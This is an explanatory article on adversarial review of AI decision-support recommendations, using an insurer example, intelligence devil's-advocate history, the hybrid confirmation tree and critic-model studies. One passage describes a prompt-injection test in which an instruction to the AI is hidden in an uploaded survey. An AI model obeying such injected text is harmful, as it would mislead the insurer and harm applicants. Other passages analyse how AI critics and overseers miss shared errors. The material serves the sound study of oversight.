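# Red-Teaming and Independent Review of AI Recommendations

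## What it means to red-team an AI recommendation

Red-teaming an AI recommendation means assigning a person, or a second AI model, to argue that the recommendation is wrong before anyone acts on it. A *decision-support system* is an AI system that recommends a decision which a person or organisation then takes. Red-teaming is needed wherever such a system advises on a loan, a diagnosis, an insurance policy or a military target. An *adversarial review* is a check meant to find reasons against the recommendation. An adversarial reviewer has to look for faults even when the recommendation seems fine, whereas a colleague giving a second opinion may just read the file and agree.

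Leaving the final decision to a person does not provide such a check, because bad advice can read well. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), people rated 240 answers from language models (AI systems that produce text) to prompts such as whether to engage an adversary's ship or retreat. On a five-point scale, the average scores for plausibility and for giving the reader something to act on were between 3.4 and 4.2, while the average for showing assumptions, sources or reasoning was 2.43. The scores suggest that people may be tempted to act on plausible answers that show little of their basis. They are little evidence of how often people do so, because the raters agreed with one another only weakly and had no real decision to make.

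### One thousand applications

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI to read 1,000 home insurance applications and recommend whether to accept each one, decline it, or refer it to a specialist. Eighty of the recommendations are wrong, meaning that a careful underwriter (the employee who decides which risks to take on) with the whole file and plenty of time would have chosen differently. Nobody at the insurer knows which 80 are wrong.

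So the insurer adds a reviewer. It might use a *critic model*, an AI model whose job is to find faults in another model's output or in its own. It might instead use a *red team*, a group of people from outside the team that produced the recommendation or the system, with the job of challenging it. Either can play *devil's advocate*, which means arguing against a position whether or not the objection is sincere. Suppose that the reviewer goes through all 1,000 recommendations and flags 140 of them:

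| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Sound recommendations | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer flags, here 48 of 80, or 60%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer flags, here 92 of 920, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged recommendations that are actually wrong, here 48 of 140, or about 34%.

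Precision depends on how common errors are, as well as on the reviewer's skill. This reviewer objects to only one sound recommendation in ten, but about two in three of its flags are mistaken because sound recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one. If 400 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer's precision would be 80%. The insurer can therefore learn very little about ordinary working days from a precision figure measured on a test set full of errors. The catch rate can also mislead on its own, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging all 1,000 applications, which would help nobody.

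A flag has no effect until someone acts on it. Suppose an underwriter reads the 140 flagged files and follows the AI on the remaining 860. She corrects 36 of the 48 wrong recommendations that the reviewer caught but accepts the other 12. She also overturns sound advice in 23 of the 92 false alarms. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong AI advice, and it causes 44 bad decisions here, which are the 12 she accepted and the 32 that nobody flagged. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct AI advice, and it causes the other 23. The reviewer caught 60% of the AI's errors, but the insurer's bad decisions fell by about 16%, from the 80 it would have made without the review to 67.

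### Two activities with one name

The AI industry usually uses "red-teaming" in a different sense. *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, by Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, gives a working definition of AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Testers of a language model converse with it and try to get it to behave incorrectly or harmfully. At the insurer, they might try to get cover for a derelict house by hiding an instruction to the AI in an uploaded survey. They work before release, when nobody's policy is at stake, and give the developer a list of weaknesses.

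Challenging a particular recommendation is a different job. The reviewer has to decide whether declining one application is right before the letter goes out. Success at one job implies little about success at the other. A model that no attacker can trick may still misjudge 80 ordinary homes, and finding a way to trick the model does not show a tester which of today's recommendations are wrong.

Pendleton and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming concentrates on how models behave and neglects how they interact with the systems around them and what follows from their output. They also cite researchers who find no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or assessment criteria. When a supplier says that outsiders red-teamed its product, a buyer can't tell from that alone whether they attacked the model or checked its advice on cases like the buyer's own. From here on, red-teaming means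 challenging a particular recommendation.

### From war games to critic models

Military red teams began by simulating an enemy to expose weaknesses. Pendleton and colleagues, who rely largely on secondary accounts, trace the use of red for the enemy to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), in *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a history of review in Israeli military intelligence, date the organised red team to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet side. The war of October 1973 pushed two countries towards applying the same suspicion to their own analysts.

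Israeli intelligence did not foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Afterwards, Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence set up an office to contest the directorate's own assessments. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the office regularly criticised the analysis divisions' papers and wrote opinion papers against them. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considered unlikely. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and their memos went straight to the director's office and all major decision makers. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against his or her own department, though few did. Kuperwasser says the office's conclusions received strong consideration, but this is an insider's judgement, since he headed the directorate's research division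 until 2006, and he gives no figures to support it.

A more dramatic version circulates widely. In *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, published in the *Toronto Star* in 2017, Kaplan wrote that the inquiry after the war produced "The Tenth Man", a rule that when nine people in a room agree, the tenth has to disagree. Sternberg and colleagues introduce this "law of the tenth man" through a scene in a zombie film, in which a Mossad agent explains it to Brad Pitt's character. Kuperwasser describes a permanent office with its own staff and access to top decision-makers, and mentions no such rule. The difference matters to anyone copying the idea, because a rule that applies only when everyone else agrees would leave most recommendations unchallenged, and whoever happens to be tenth may have neither the time nor the knowledge to build a case.

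The office did not protect Israel from surprise either. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). Its head later told Israeli television that he had tried to challenge the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He made the case in writing on 21 and 26 September, in a speech on the 26th, and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. Hamas attacked on 7 October. Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have helped, because the leadership held its view so firmly. In the terms of the insurer's table, the reviewer raised the flag and the people in charge followed the original advice anyway.

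The same 1973 war had embarrassed American intelligence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted consensus to be challenged automatically, and his staff spent more than a year on proposals. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, found no record that Colby ever acted on them. The idea returned after the attacks of September 2001, when the CIA set up a "Red Cell" to write papers that were meant to provoke thought, not to be authoritative. A 2004 law then made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for alternative analysis, which the law equated with "red team analysis".

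Critic models can help when human reviewers don't have time to read everything. *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the Israeli book for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, quotes the book as saying that a small review department cannot read all the material a intelligence enterprise produces, and that the volume keeps growing. A critic model can go through all 1,000 applications. An insurer can also judge the result more easily than an intelligence service can. According to INSS, the book holds that a review office's worth lies in the competition it creates between interpretations, not in how often events prove it right. That may be the best available standard for an office that faces a handful of wars in a generation, but an insurer with a thousand recommendations to examine can count how often its reviewers were right.

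### How a reviewer can agree with a wrong answer

Reading everything does not help a reviewer who has learned to overlook the same things as the system. Richard Shryock, who led the American post-mortem on 1973, saw the same problem in human analysts. He argued that they suffer from preconceptions, a self-reinforcing consensus, and immersion in the daily flow of reports. Marchio quotes his conclusion that the challenger should be someone who "does not have preconceptions (at least not the same ones as the pros)".

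An AI model's preconceptions come from its *training signal*, which consists of the data, human ratings and automatic scores from which it learned what counts as a good answer. Training adjusts the model to give answers that score better against this signal, so the model also learns the signal's errors and gaps.

Suppose that the insurer trained its system on ten years of old applications and the claims that followed. Those years were dry, and houses beside one river produced no flood claims, so the system learned to recommend accepting them. The insurer now trains a critic model on the same files and instructs it to find fault. The critic may pick out old wiring, a bad roof or an undeclared claim, but it doesn't flag the river because nothing in its training marked the river as a danger. Nobody rigged the review, and an honest underwriter who had learned the trade from the same ten years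 would accept the same houses.

This is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that the system makes and the reviewer reliably misses. Suppose 30 of the insurer's 80 errors involve riverside houses. The critic can then catch at most 50 of the 80. If it catches 48 of those 50, its catch rate is the 60% in the table, which looks mediocre even though the critic is excellent on everything except riverside houses. The 32 errors it misses also do more harm than 32 scattered ones would, because 30 of them involve houses on the same river, and one flood can reach them all.

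Telling the critic to be harsher does not fix this. It will probably produce more complaints about roofs and raise the false alarm rate. The signal can be misleading because of ratings as well as data. If the people who scored both models' practice answers preferred a confident tone, both models may have learned to treat confidence as a mark of quality. Agreement between the system and the critic is then weak evidence that the recommendation is right. The evidence is weaker when their *error correlation* is higher, meaning that the two are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

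### What the designer has to decide

Anyone setting up a review has to decide when it happens, who does it, what the reviewer sees, and what happens to an objection. Colby's officials argued over most of this in 1974 and 1975, and their disagreements apply to the insurer with little change.

Some of the officials whom Marchio quotes wanted the devil's advocate to start work before analysts wrote a paper, and others wanted a draft to attack. Tight deadlines ruled out review for some papers, which raised the question of which ones to review. General Samuel Wilson, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, proposed to appoint a devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or very damaging if wrong. An insurer could likewise review only large policies and disputed cases, but controversy is a poor guide to shared blind spots, because no one disputes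 the riverside houses. Wilson's predecessor, General Daniel Graham, seems to have been right to think that artificial dissent might help most with estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

A different perspective and experience are both reasons to choose a reviewer, but they can favor different people. Shryock held that a challenge is valuable mainly because the challenger has a different perspective, and less because of the breadth of the challenger's knowledge. The Israeli office, by contrast, relied on seasoned officers whom the analysts respected enough to listen to. At the insurer, a flood engineer with no background in underwriting may be the one who asks about the river, while a veteran underwriter will raise fewer silly objections. For a critic model, the corresponding question is whether it learned from different material than the system it reviews.

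The material a reviewer receives limits what they can find. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of an application, for example, cannot discover what the summary left out. The recommendation must also be definite enough to attack. INSS's account describes an Israeli complaint that analysts' arguments often ran together or didn't make clear how firm they were, and a "decline" without reasons is even harder to challenge. More material is not always better, though. Shryock wanted a challenger who did not read every scrap of current reporting, because reading it all had given the analysts their habits of mind.

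It also matters who receives the objection. One American intelligence officer asked what anybody was supposed to do after the devil's advocate had stated another position: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" Shryock answered that the objection should go mainly to the analyst, as a prompt to think again. The Israeli office sent its objections to the top. At the insurer, a flag could freeze the application until a second underwriter rules on it, go to the team that maintains the system, or go to the decision maker as a note. The note is the cheapest option and the easiest to ignore. Access to the top did not help the head of the Israeli office in September 2023, so the insurer would do well to require a written answer to every flag before the letter goes out.

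## Where in the decision the review should come

Requiring a written answer to every flag does nothing about errors that nobody flags. Whether an underwriter notices an error may depend on what she read before she formed a view, so the insurer has to decide when to show her the AI's recommendation.

Usually, the underwriter opens an application with the AI's "accept" already at the top of the page and decides whether to follow it. In a *blind-first review*, she reads the file and records her own decision before seeing the AI's, and may then change her mind. In a third arrangement, the underwriter and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision letter goes out, and if they disagree, a second underwriter decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this third arrangement the *hybrid confirmation tree*.

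They object that the success of ordinary advice depends on people telling good AI advice from bad, which people do poorly. With the tree, people only have to be good at the original job.

### How the tree reaches its accuracy

Suppose that every decision has two possible answers, and that people and the AI make their mistakes independently of one another. Write pH for the share of cases that a person gets right alone, and pAI for the share that the AI gets right. The tree can then arrive at the right answer by three routes:

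- The first person and the AI are both right, which happens in pH × pAI of cases.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: pH × (1 − pAI) × pH.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: (1 − pH) × pAI × pH.

The tree's accuracy is pH·pAI + pH²(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the three routes contribute 0.60, 0.1125 and 0.15, for a total of 86.25%. The tree is therefore more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even though neither has improved.

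The tree needs a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happens here in 35% of cases. Three people of the same skill deciding by majority vote would be right 84.4% of the time. Even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed, the vote would take about 2.4 human judgements per case, compared with 1.35 for the tree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on six real datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

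Weak human judges can undo the benefit. On one task in *Beyond AI advice*, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With those figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%, far below the AI alone, because in close to half of the disagreements a tiebreaker who is barely better than chance overrules an AI that is usually right.

### Ten datasets and a simulated workflow

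Berger and colleagues simulated the confirmation tree using ten existing datasets, which hold 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The people had diagnosed skin lesions and growths seen during colonoscopies, judged whether reviews were positive or whether they were genuine, looked for deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's stored answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged without AI help, treating one as the first person and the other as the tiebreaker. They then compared the tree's simulated decisions with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

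The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. For beer reviews, the difference was too small to matter in practice. The tree required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, though the paper's cost table gives a minimum of 20%, for expert endoscopists.

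Explanations from the AI did not remove the tree's advantage in most of the tests. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 variations, and the tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the hotel reviews, where people would have done better to follow the AI every time.

The tiebreaker's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the researchers sorted these judges into thirds by unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat ordinary advice by 17 points when the first judge was weak and by 5.6 points when the first judge was strong. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. An insurer with one excellent underwriter should therefore reserve her for settling disagreements.

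The simulation leaves out how people behave once they know the arrangement. Its tiebreakers were ordinary participants who didn't know they were breaking a tie. A real second underwriter would know that two judges had disagreed, might guess which answer came from the AI, and could examine the file more closely or defer to the AI. The first underwriter, knowing that the AI was also reading the file, might read it less carefully. The decisions in the simulation also had only two possible answers, whereas the insurer's AI can accept, decline or refer. With three answers, the two underwriters and the AI can all differ, so the insurer would need a rule for three-way disagreements.

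### More accurate overall, worse when the AI is wrong

When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.89 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.19 points less accurate than people who had no AI. This second result matters most for catching the AI's mistakes, but the average hides it. The tree was still more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

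The difference comes from how each arrangement settles a disagreement. In the tree, tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Advised people who disagreed with the AI rejected its answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

Much of that 80% reflects reluctance to change one's mind rather than vigilance, since the same people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues separate a person's willingness to take advice from the ability to tell correct advice from wrong, which they measure on a scale where zero means no ability. Their formula gives about 0.43 for the pooled rates of following correct advice (34%) and wrong advice (20%). Someone who scored 1 and had no bias toward accepting or rejecting advice would follow 69% of correct advice and 31% of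 wrong advice.

A design can be more accurate overall yet catch fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong. But both people must be right to correct an AI error, because one has to object and the other has to uphold the objection. The table shows the results for people who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. In these calculations, people with advice start from their own answer and change it at the rates that Berger and colleagues observed.

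| | Person alone | Person with advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes independent** | | | |
| AI right | 75.0% | 83.5% | 93.8% |
| AI wrong | 75.0% | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| All cases | 75.0% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| **People right on only half of the AI's errors** | | | |
| AI right | 81.3% | 87.6% | 96.5% |
| AI wrong | 50.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| All cases | 75.0% | 78.1% | 82.2% |

The lower half of the table is closer to the real data, in which tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers slightly less than half the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Here the tree is about 4 points more accurate than advice overall but 15 points less accurate when the AI is wrong, which is roughly the pattern in the ten datasets. The tree's overall accuracy is only 4 points lower than in the upper half, so someone watching only that figure could easily miss that the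 share of AI errors it corrects drops from 56% to 25%.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Based on the paper's averages, switching 100 decisions from advice to the tree would prevent about eight cases of under-reliance and add just under three cases of over-reliance. The switch does net harm if letting an AI error stand is more than about three times as harmful as overruling correct advice. That ratio doesn't seem far-fetched when the first mistake involves a house that may flood and the second turns away a good customer. A more accurate AI would raise the threshold, because there would be fewer AI errors to let through.

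Catching the AI's errors is also different from detecting a feature such as a cancer or a deepfake. In all ten datasets, the tree had a higher *true positive rate* than advice, meaning that it correctly identified more of the cases that had the feature. A screening clinic that wants to find more cancers could reasonably choose the tree, but an auditor who wants to know how often staff overrule a mistaken AI would draw the opposite conclusion.

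### Errors that agreement hides

The tree closes a case as soon as the first person and the AI agree, so the second person never reviews an error that both made. In the upper half of the table, these shared errors occur in 5% of all cases and account for a little over a third of the tree's final mistakes. In the lower half, they occur in 10% of cases and account for more than half of the mistakes.

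If the first underwriter overlooks the same risk from the river as the AI did, they will approve the 30 riverside houses without any disagreement, and even a skilled tiebreaker will never see those cases.

In the six-dataset paper, Berger and colleagues explored the same weakness mathematically by varying how closely people's decisions correlated with the AI's and with one another's. When both correlations were high, they found no combination of AI and human accuracy at which the tree beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. The tree did best when the AI and the people were about equally accurate and their decisions were not too closely correlated.

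Nobody in the tree has the job of finding fault, as a devil's advocate would, so the insurer can't rely on the tree as an adversarial review. The insurer could add one by sending a random sample of the agreed cases to a reviewer whose task is to attack them.

The insurer could also change what happens after a disagreement. Under the tree, the first underwriter's objection is one vote out of three, and a tiebreaker can overrule it. If the insurer blocked every recommendation she disputed, it would stop 75% of the AI's errors in the upper half of the table, compared with the 56% corrected under the tree. It would also block 25% of the sound recommendations. That is tolerable if a block means another day's work on the file. It is much less tolerable if a block means a refusal, or in military targeting, where there may be no time for a second review.

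A middle course is to tune the AI. Berger and colleagues point out that developers can set a model to favour one kind of mistake over another, which is hard to do with people. An AI tuned towards declining would disagree more often with an underwriter who wants to accept, and so send more risky houses to the second underwriter. Tuning would not help with a danger that the AI had never learned to recognise.

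### Blind first, and what the second look changes

The ten datasets can't show whether blind-first review beats advice first, because the comparison group mixes the two. In the rearrest and deepfake datasets and one of the skin cancer datasets, people answered, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. In the beer and book reviews, the advice appeared alongside the case. The tree's lead over advice was 4.6 to 5.8 points in the first three datasets and 0.3 to 2.2 in the other two. This is very weak evidence that advice first works better, because the tasks and the people were so different. The rearrest experiment assigned some people to see the prediction first and others to answer first, but Berger and colleagues used only those who answered first.

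Doctors in an intensive-care study also made their own judgments before they saw an AI's output. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built an AI agent called Decision2Care that chooses which of a patient's records to read and then estimates the chance of death. Three intensive-care clinicians each assessed the same 72 patients, using the records available eight hours after arrival in the emergency department. In the first stage, they saw neither the agent's output nor what had happened to the patient. They predicted whether and when the patient would die, rated their certainty, and marked the records they considered essential. In the second stage, they saw which records the agent had read, in what order, and what it had predicted, but they still didn't know the outcome.

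In the second stage, the clinicians rated the agent's work and noted whether they agreed with its prediction, but the paper reports no revised predictions to compare with their first ones. It therefore can't show whether seeing the agent's output led the clinicians to correct wrong answers or led them to abandon correct ones.

The ratings show how lenient clinicians can be when they review a prediction. They reviewed each of the 72 cases three times, and in 182 of the 216 reviews (84%) they rated the agent's prediction at least defensible. Yet Bao and colleagues had deliberately chosen many cases in which the agent was wrong, and its prediction about survival to 90 days failed in 33 of the 72. Even if the clinicians approved the prediction in all 117 reviews of correct predictions, they must also have approved it in at least 65 of the 99 reviews of wrong ones.

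This is less damning than it sounds, because a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, and the middle of the rating scale meant "defensible, I would differ". But an insurer that asked its reviewers only whether a recommendation was defensible would let many errors through. The three clinicians also co-authored the paper, which is a reason for caution about their ratings.

The blind predictions are more informative. Of the 33 cases that the agent got wrong, a majority of the three clinicians would have contradicted it in only 13. In the other 20, at least two clinicians were also wrong, and in 10 of those all three were. The agent can't have influenced them, because they hadn't seen its output. They also had every record available to the agent, a median of 124 per patient, of which it read roughly half. More likely, these patients' outcomes were hard to predict from what anyone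 knew at eight hours. The clinicians said they were unsure or rather unsure about half of their 90-day predictions. Judging blind keeps a reviewer from being influenced by the AI, but doesn't help when the file lacks the evidence needed to predict the outcome.

Making a blind judgement first also takes longer. Clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes of active time to make their own prediction, and another 1.2 minutes to review the agent's work. If the insurer's underwriters worked at that pace, blind judgements on 1,000 applications would take about 57 hours, not including time to review the AI's recommendations. A small insurer may prefer to get blind judgements on a random sample and show underwriters the AI's advice first for the rest.

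The best reason to require some blind judgements is the record they leave. If an underwriter sees the AI's advice first, her "accept" might be her own view or the AI's, and she may not know which. If she judges blind first, the insurer has her original answer, the AI's answer and her final answer. Once a careful re-examination has established which answer was right, the insurer can count how often the advice corrected her mistakes and how often it caused them. Berger and colleagues could observe such changes directly only in the datasets where the same people judged with and without advice. In the others, they had to infer the changes by comparing groups.

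## Setting up a critic model

Nobody in the confirmation tree has the job of finding fault. A critic model can take that job for all 1,000 applications, but the insurer first has to decide what the critic sees, what it looks for and how hostile it is. The insurer must also choose what form the objections take, who revises the recommendation, how many rounds to allow, and when a person takes over. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, made all of these choices for an AI that advises commercial underwriters and published a shortened version of the critic's instructions.

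### An underwriting critic, step by step

The system first gathers the application, inspection reports, financial statements, the client's history and the insurer's guidelines. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then picks out the risks, checks them against the guidelines and works out a provisional premium. Its draft contains a recommendation (accept, decline or refer), the supporting facts with a source for each, and open questions.

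The same model then acts as the critic, with different instructions, and receives the draft and the reasoning behind it. The instructions tell it to behave as a sceptical internal reviewer. It must check every stated fact against the application and look for unsupported assumptions, breaches of the guidelines and faulty logic. It must also invent at least one adverse scenario and test whether the recommendation would still hold. It may approve the draft only if it can verify every claim that matters. Its output is a numbered list of issues, each with a severity grade, followed by a verdict of "approved" or "requires revision". If it finds no issues, it must say so and justify that conclusion.

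The first model revises its draft only once to answer the objections. Neither model can issue a policy. An underwriter reads the revised recommendation, can question the system about it in a chat, and then accepts, changes or overrides it.

In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. Without the critic, the system recommended accepting the restaurant at standard rates. The critic flagged the conflict, and the revised recommendation made cover conditional on resolving it.

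### The test on 500 cases

Roy and Singh ran 500 cases with and without the critic in late 2025 and compared the recommendations with experts' decisions.

| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Estimated model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

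A typical unsupported claim was that a property had a monitored alarm when the application mentioned none. The critic caught 87% of genuine issues, and revision fixed 91% of the issues it flagged. It improved accuracy more on the 150 complex cases (from 85% to 93%) than on the 100 simple ones (from 98% to 99%).

If those numbers hold, 26 cents and five minutes per case are well worth spending. There are several reasons to doubt they would hold elsewhere.

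### Was it the critic?

The version with the critic also had about twice as much compute per case. Roy and Singh did not test giving the first model a second pass at its own draft with the same total compute, so the second look may have produced the gain regardless of the adversarial instructions.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) compared several ways of reviewing code, using the same model on 105 programming problems. The model's first attempts passed 77% of the time. The pass rate was still 77% when the model criticised and revised its own code, and when a separate call to the model reviewed the code. With two independent reviewers, it was 75%. It rose only with more elaborate arrangements, to 82% with three reviewers and a fourth agent to merge their verdicts, and to 87% with one reviewer and a critic that challenged the review.

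The single reviewer is the closest match to Roy and Singh's critic, and it added nothing. This doesn't refute the underwriting result, because checking a claim against a menu is easier than spotting a bug by reading, and 105 problems is a small set. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that one sceptical reviewer will add four points.

Using one model for both roles also makes it more likely that the critic will miss what the first model missed. Roy and Singh report a case in which a day-care centre on the premises should have triggered a special rule, but neither the first model nor the critic fully recognised this.

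### What counted as right

The human baseline is 100% by construction, because the experts' decisions defined the correct answers. An insurer can't use it to estimate how often underwriters err, and a system would be marked wrong for avoiding any mistake the experts made. Elsewhere, the paper gives a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases, which is inconsistent with 100% overall.

It's also hard to tell where the cases came from. Roy and Singh say they took them from a dataset by the company Snorkel AI, and that experienced underwriters settled the correct decision in each by consensus. Snorkel's own descriptions don't match this well. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations between an AI assistant and a simulated underwriter about fictional companies, with six kinds of task, such as choosing a deductible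 or checking whether the insurer covers that type of business. According to Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025), human experts helped write the business rules and checked that the scenarios were realistic. But software generated the reference answers from the task data, according to Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite*. None of the three mentions inspection reports, menus or a choice between accepting, declining and referring. Roy and Singh may have added documents and collected decisions themselves, but they don't describe doing so.

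### Errors that the totals leave out

With the critic, accuracy on the 500 cases rose from 92% to 96%, so errors fell from 40 to 20. Wrongful acceptances fell from 18 to 5, and wrongful refusals from about 10 to 5. Roy and Singh don't say what the other errors were, about 12 without the critic and 10 with it. Some may be cases that belonged with a specialist. Others may be recommendations with needless conditions attached, since the paper's list of failures puts unnecessary refusals and restrictions together at about 3% of cases. The critic hardly reduced these other errors, which made up half of those that remained.

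The critic may also have led the system to change some correct recommendations to wrong ones. The paper's significance test uses only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the critic had corrected 20 errors and caused none, the p value (the probability of a result this lopsided if the critic made no difference) would have been about two in a million. The reported value is 0.003. That is consistent with roughly 30 to 33 corrections and 10 to 13 new errors, so at least half of the final 20 errors would be new. Some of the new errors could be due to chance, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

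The paper's "false positive rate" of 12% is the share of flags that turned out to be non-issues when people checked them, not the share of sound recommendations that the critic flagged. The critic flagged 225 cases (45%), but only about 40 recommendations were wrong. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the roughly 460 sound ones, which is a false alarm rate of 40% or more in the sense used for the insurer's table.

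Many of those flags were valid but didn't change the decision, such as a note that a risk factor was missing. The 87% catch rate also includes issues that don't affect the decision, so the insurer can't compare it with the 60% of wrong recommendations that its own reviewer caught. If the insurer froze every application that such a critic flagged, it would freeze nearly half its business, so it would have to freeze only those where an objection, if true, would change the recommendation.

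### What the critic sees

A critic needs the source documents. Without the menu, Roy and Singh's critic could not have found the bar. When the documents are too long to hand over whole, the critic can use tools to search them. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, from the workplace messaging company Slack, describes a team of AI agents that the company built to investigate security alerts. "Expert" agents search different kinds of records and report findings, a critic reviews the findings, and a "director" decides what to ask next. The critic receives a summary of the findings and can open any search that an expert ran, along with the raw results, according to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*. In one investigation, an expert judged that a process handled credentials safely, but the critic found a credential exposed in a command, and the director redirected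 the investigation.

It is less clear whether the critic should also see the system's reasoning. Slack warns that sharing too much between agents encourages confirmation bias, which would make a critic too agreeable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead found that when AI overseers saw more detailed reasoning, they rejected more right recommendations without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Between no reasoning and the fullest version, these false alarms rose from 37% to 58% for one model and from 58% to 96% for another. They rose much less for two versions of Anthropic's Opus, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. A little extra suspicion was justified because the fullest version included a flawed check.

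The insurer could give its critic the recommendation, the cited facts and the whole file, and hold back the reasoning behind the recommendation until the critic has listed its objections. Neither source tested that order, so both orders would be worth testing on old cases.

### What it looks for

Slack's prototype was a single prompt of about 300 words, which included advice to question the evidence. That had mixed success. Slack got much more predictable behaviour once it made the questioning a separate task with a fixed output format.

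Asking a critic model to do too much at once can make its verdicts less accurate. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models that had to judge a piece of code, justify the judgement and propose a fix all at once often rejected correct code. A critic that has to propose a fix may look for a fault that needs one. It seems safer to ask for the verdict first, and for a fix only if the critic finds a fault.

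Slack tells its critic to judge only the findings it is given, because broad, open-ended questions make it more likely to invent things. Roy and Singh's critic has to invent a scenario for every file. The scenario might expose a fragile recommendation, but it also gives the first model something to react to when nothing is wrong. It may have caused some of the needless restrictions, but Roy and Singh didn't test the critic without it. Qiu and Gill saw similar harm in a programming task. A reviewer asked what would happen if a user did something the task didn't cover, and the critic didn't reject the question. The main model then rewrote code it should have left alone, and its patch failed tests that a simpler patch had passed.

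Slack also has its critic arrange the credible findings into one consistent timeline and drop those that don't fit. This should remove many fabricated findings. It could also remove a true finding that contradicts a mistaken consensus, and an insurer of riverside houses would especially need to keep such a finding.

### How hostile it should be

Slack calls the relationship between its critic and its experts "weakly adversarial". The critic gives each finding a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on how well the evidence supports it. Of 170,000 findings, it rated 37.7% trustworthy and scored 25.8% below the threshold for plausible. Roy and Singh's critic is harsher and presumes that a draft fails until every important claim checks out.

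Neither account shows which stance catches more errors in this kind of work. Slack reports no comparison with a more hostile critic and no independent count of how many of its critic's scores were right. Hostile wording may get the critic to check facts it would otherwise skip, but it probably also makes it object when it has less doubt, so false alarms rise along with catches.

The milder design, in which the critic gives scores, therefore has a practical advantage. The insurer can review a few hundred old cases before choosing a cut-off. If the critic returns only "approved" or "requires revision", the cut-off depends on the wording of the prompt, and changing it means rewriting the instructions and testing them again.

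### Arguing against an explanation

A critic can also challenge the explanation that comes with a recommendation. Some loan-scoring systems come with a separate tool that estimates how much each factor, such as income or debt, moved the score. Developers increasingly use language models to turn those estimates into readable prose. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) warn that this prose can make a wrong prediction more convincing. They cite a loan-approval experiment with 306 people in which a chat assistant's plausible explanations led users to trust incorrect predictions.

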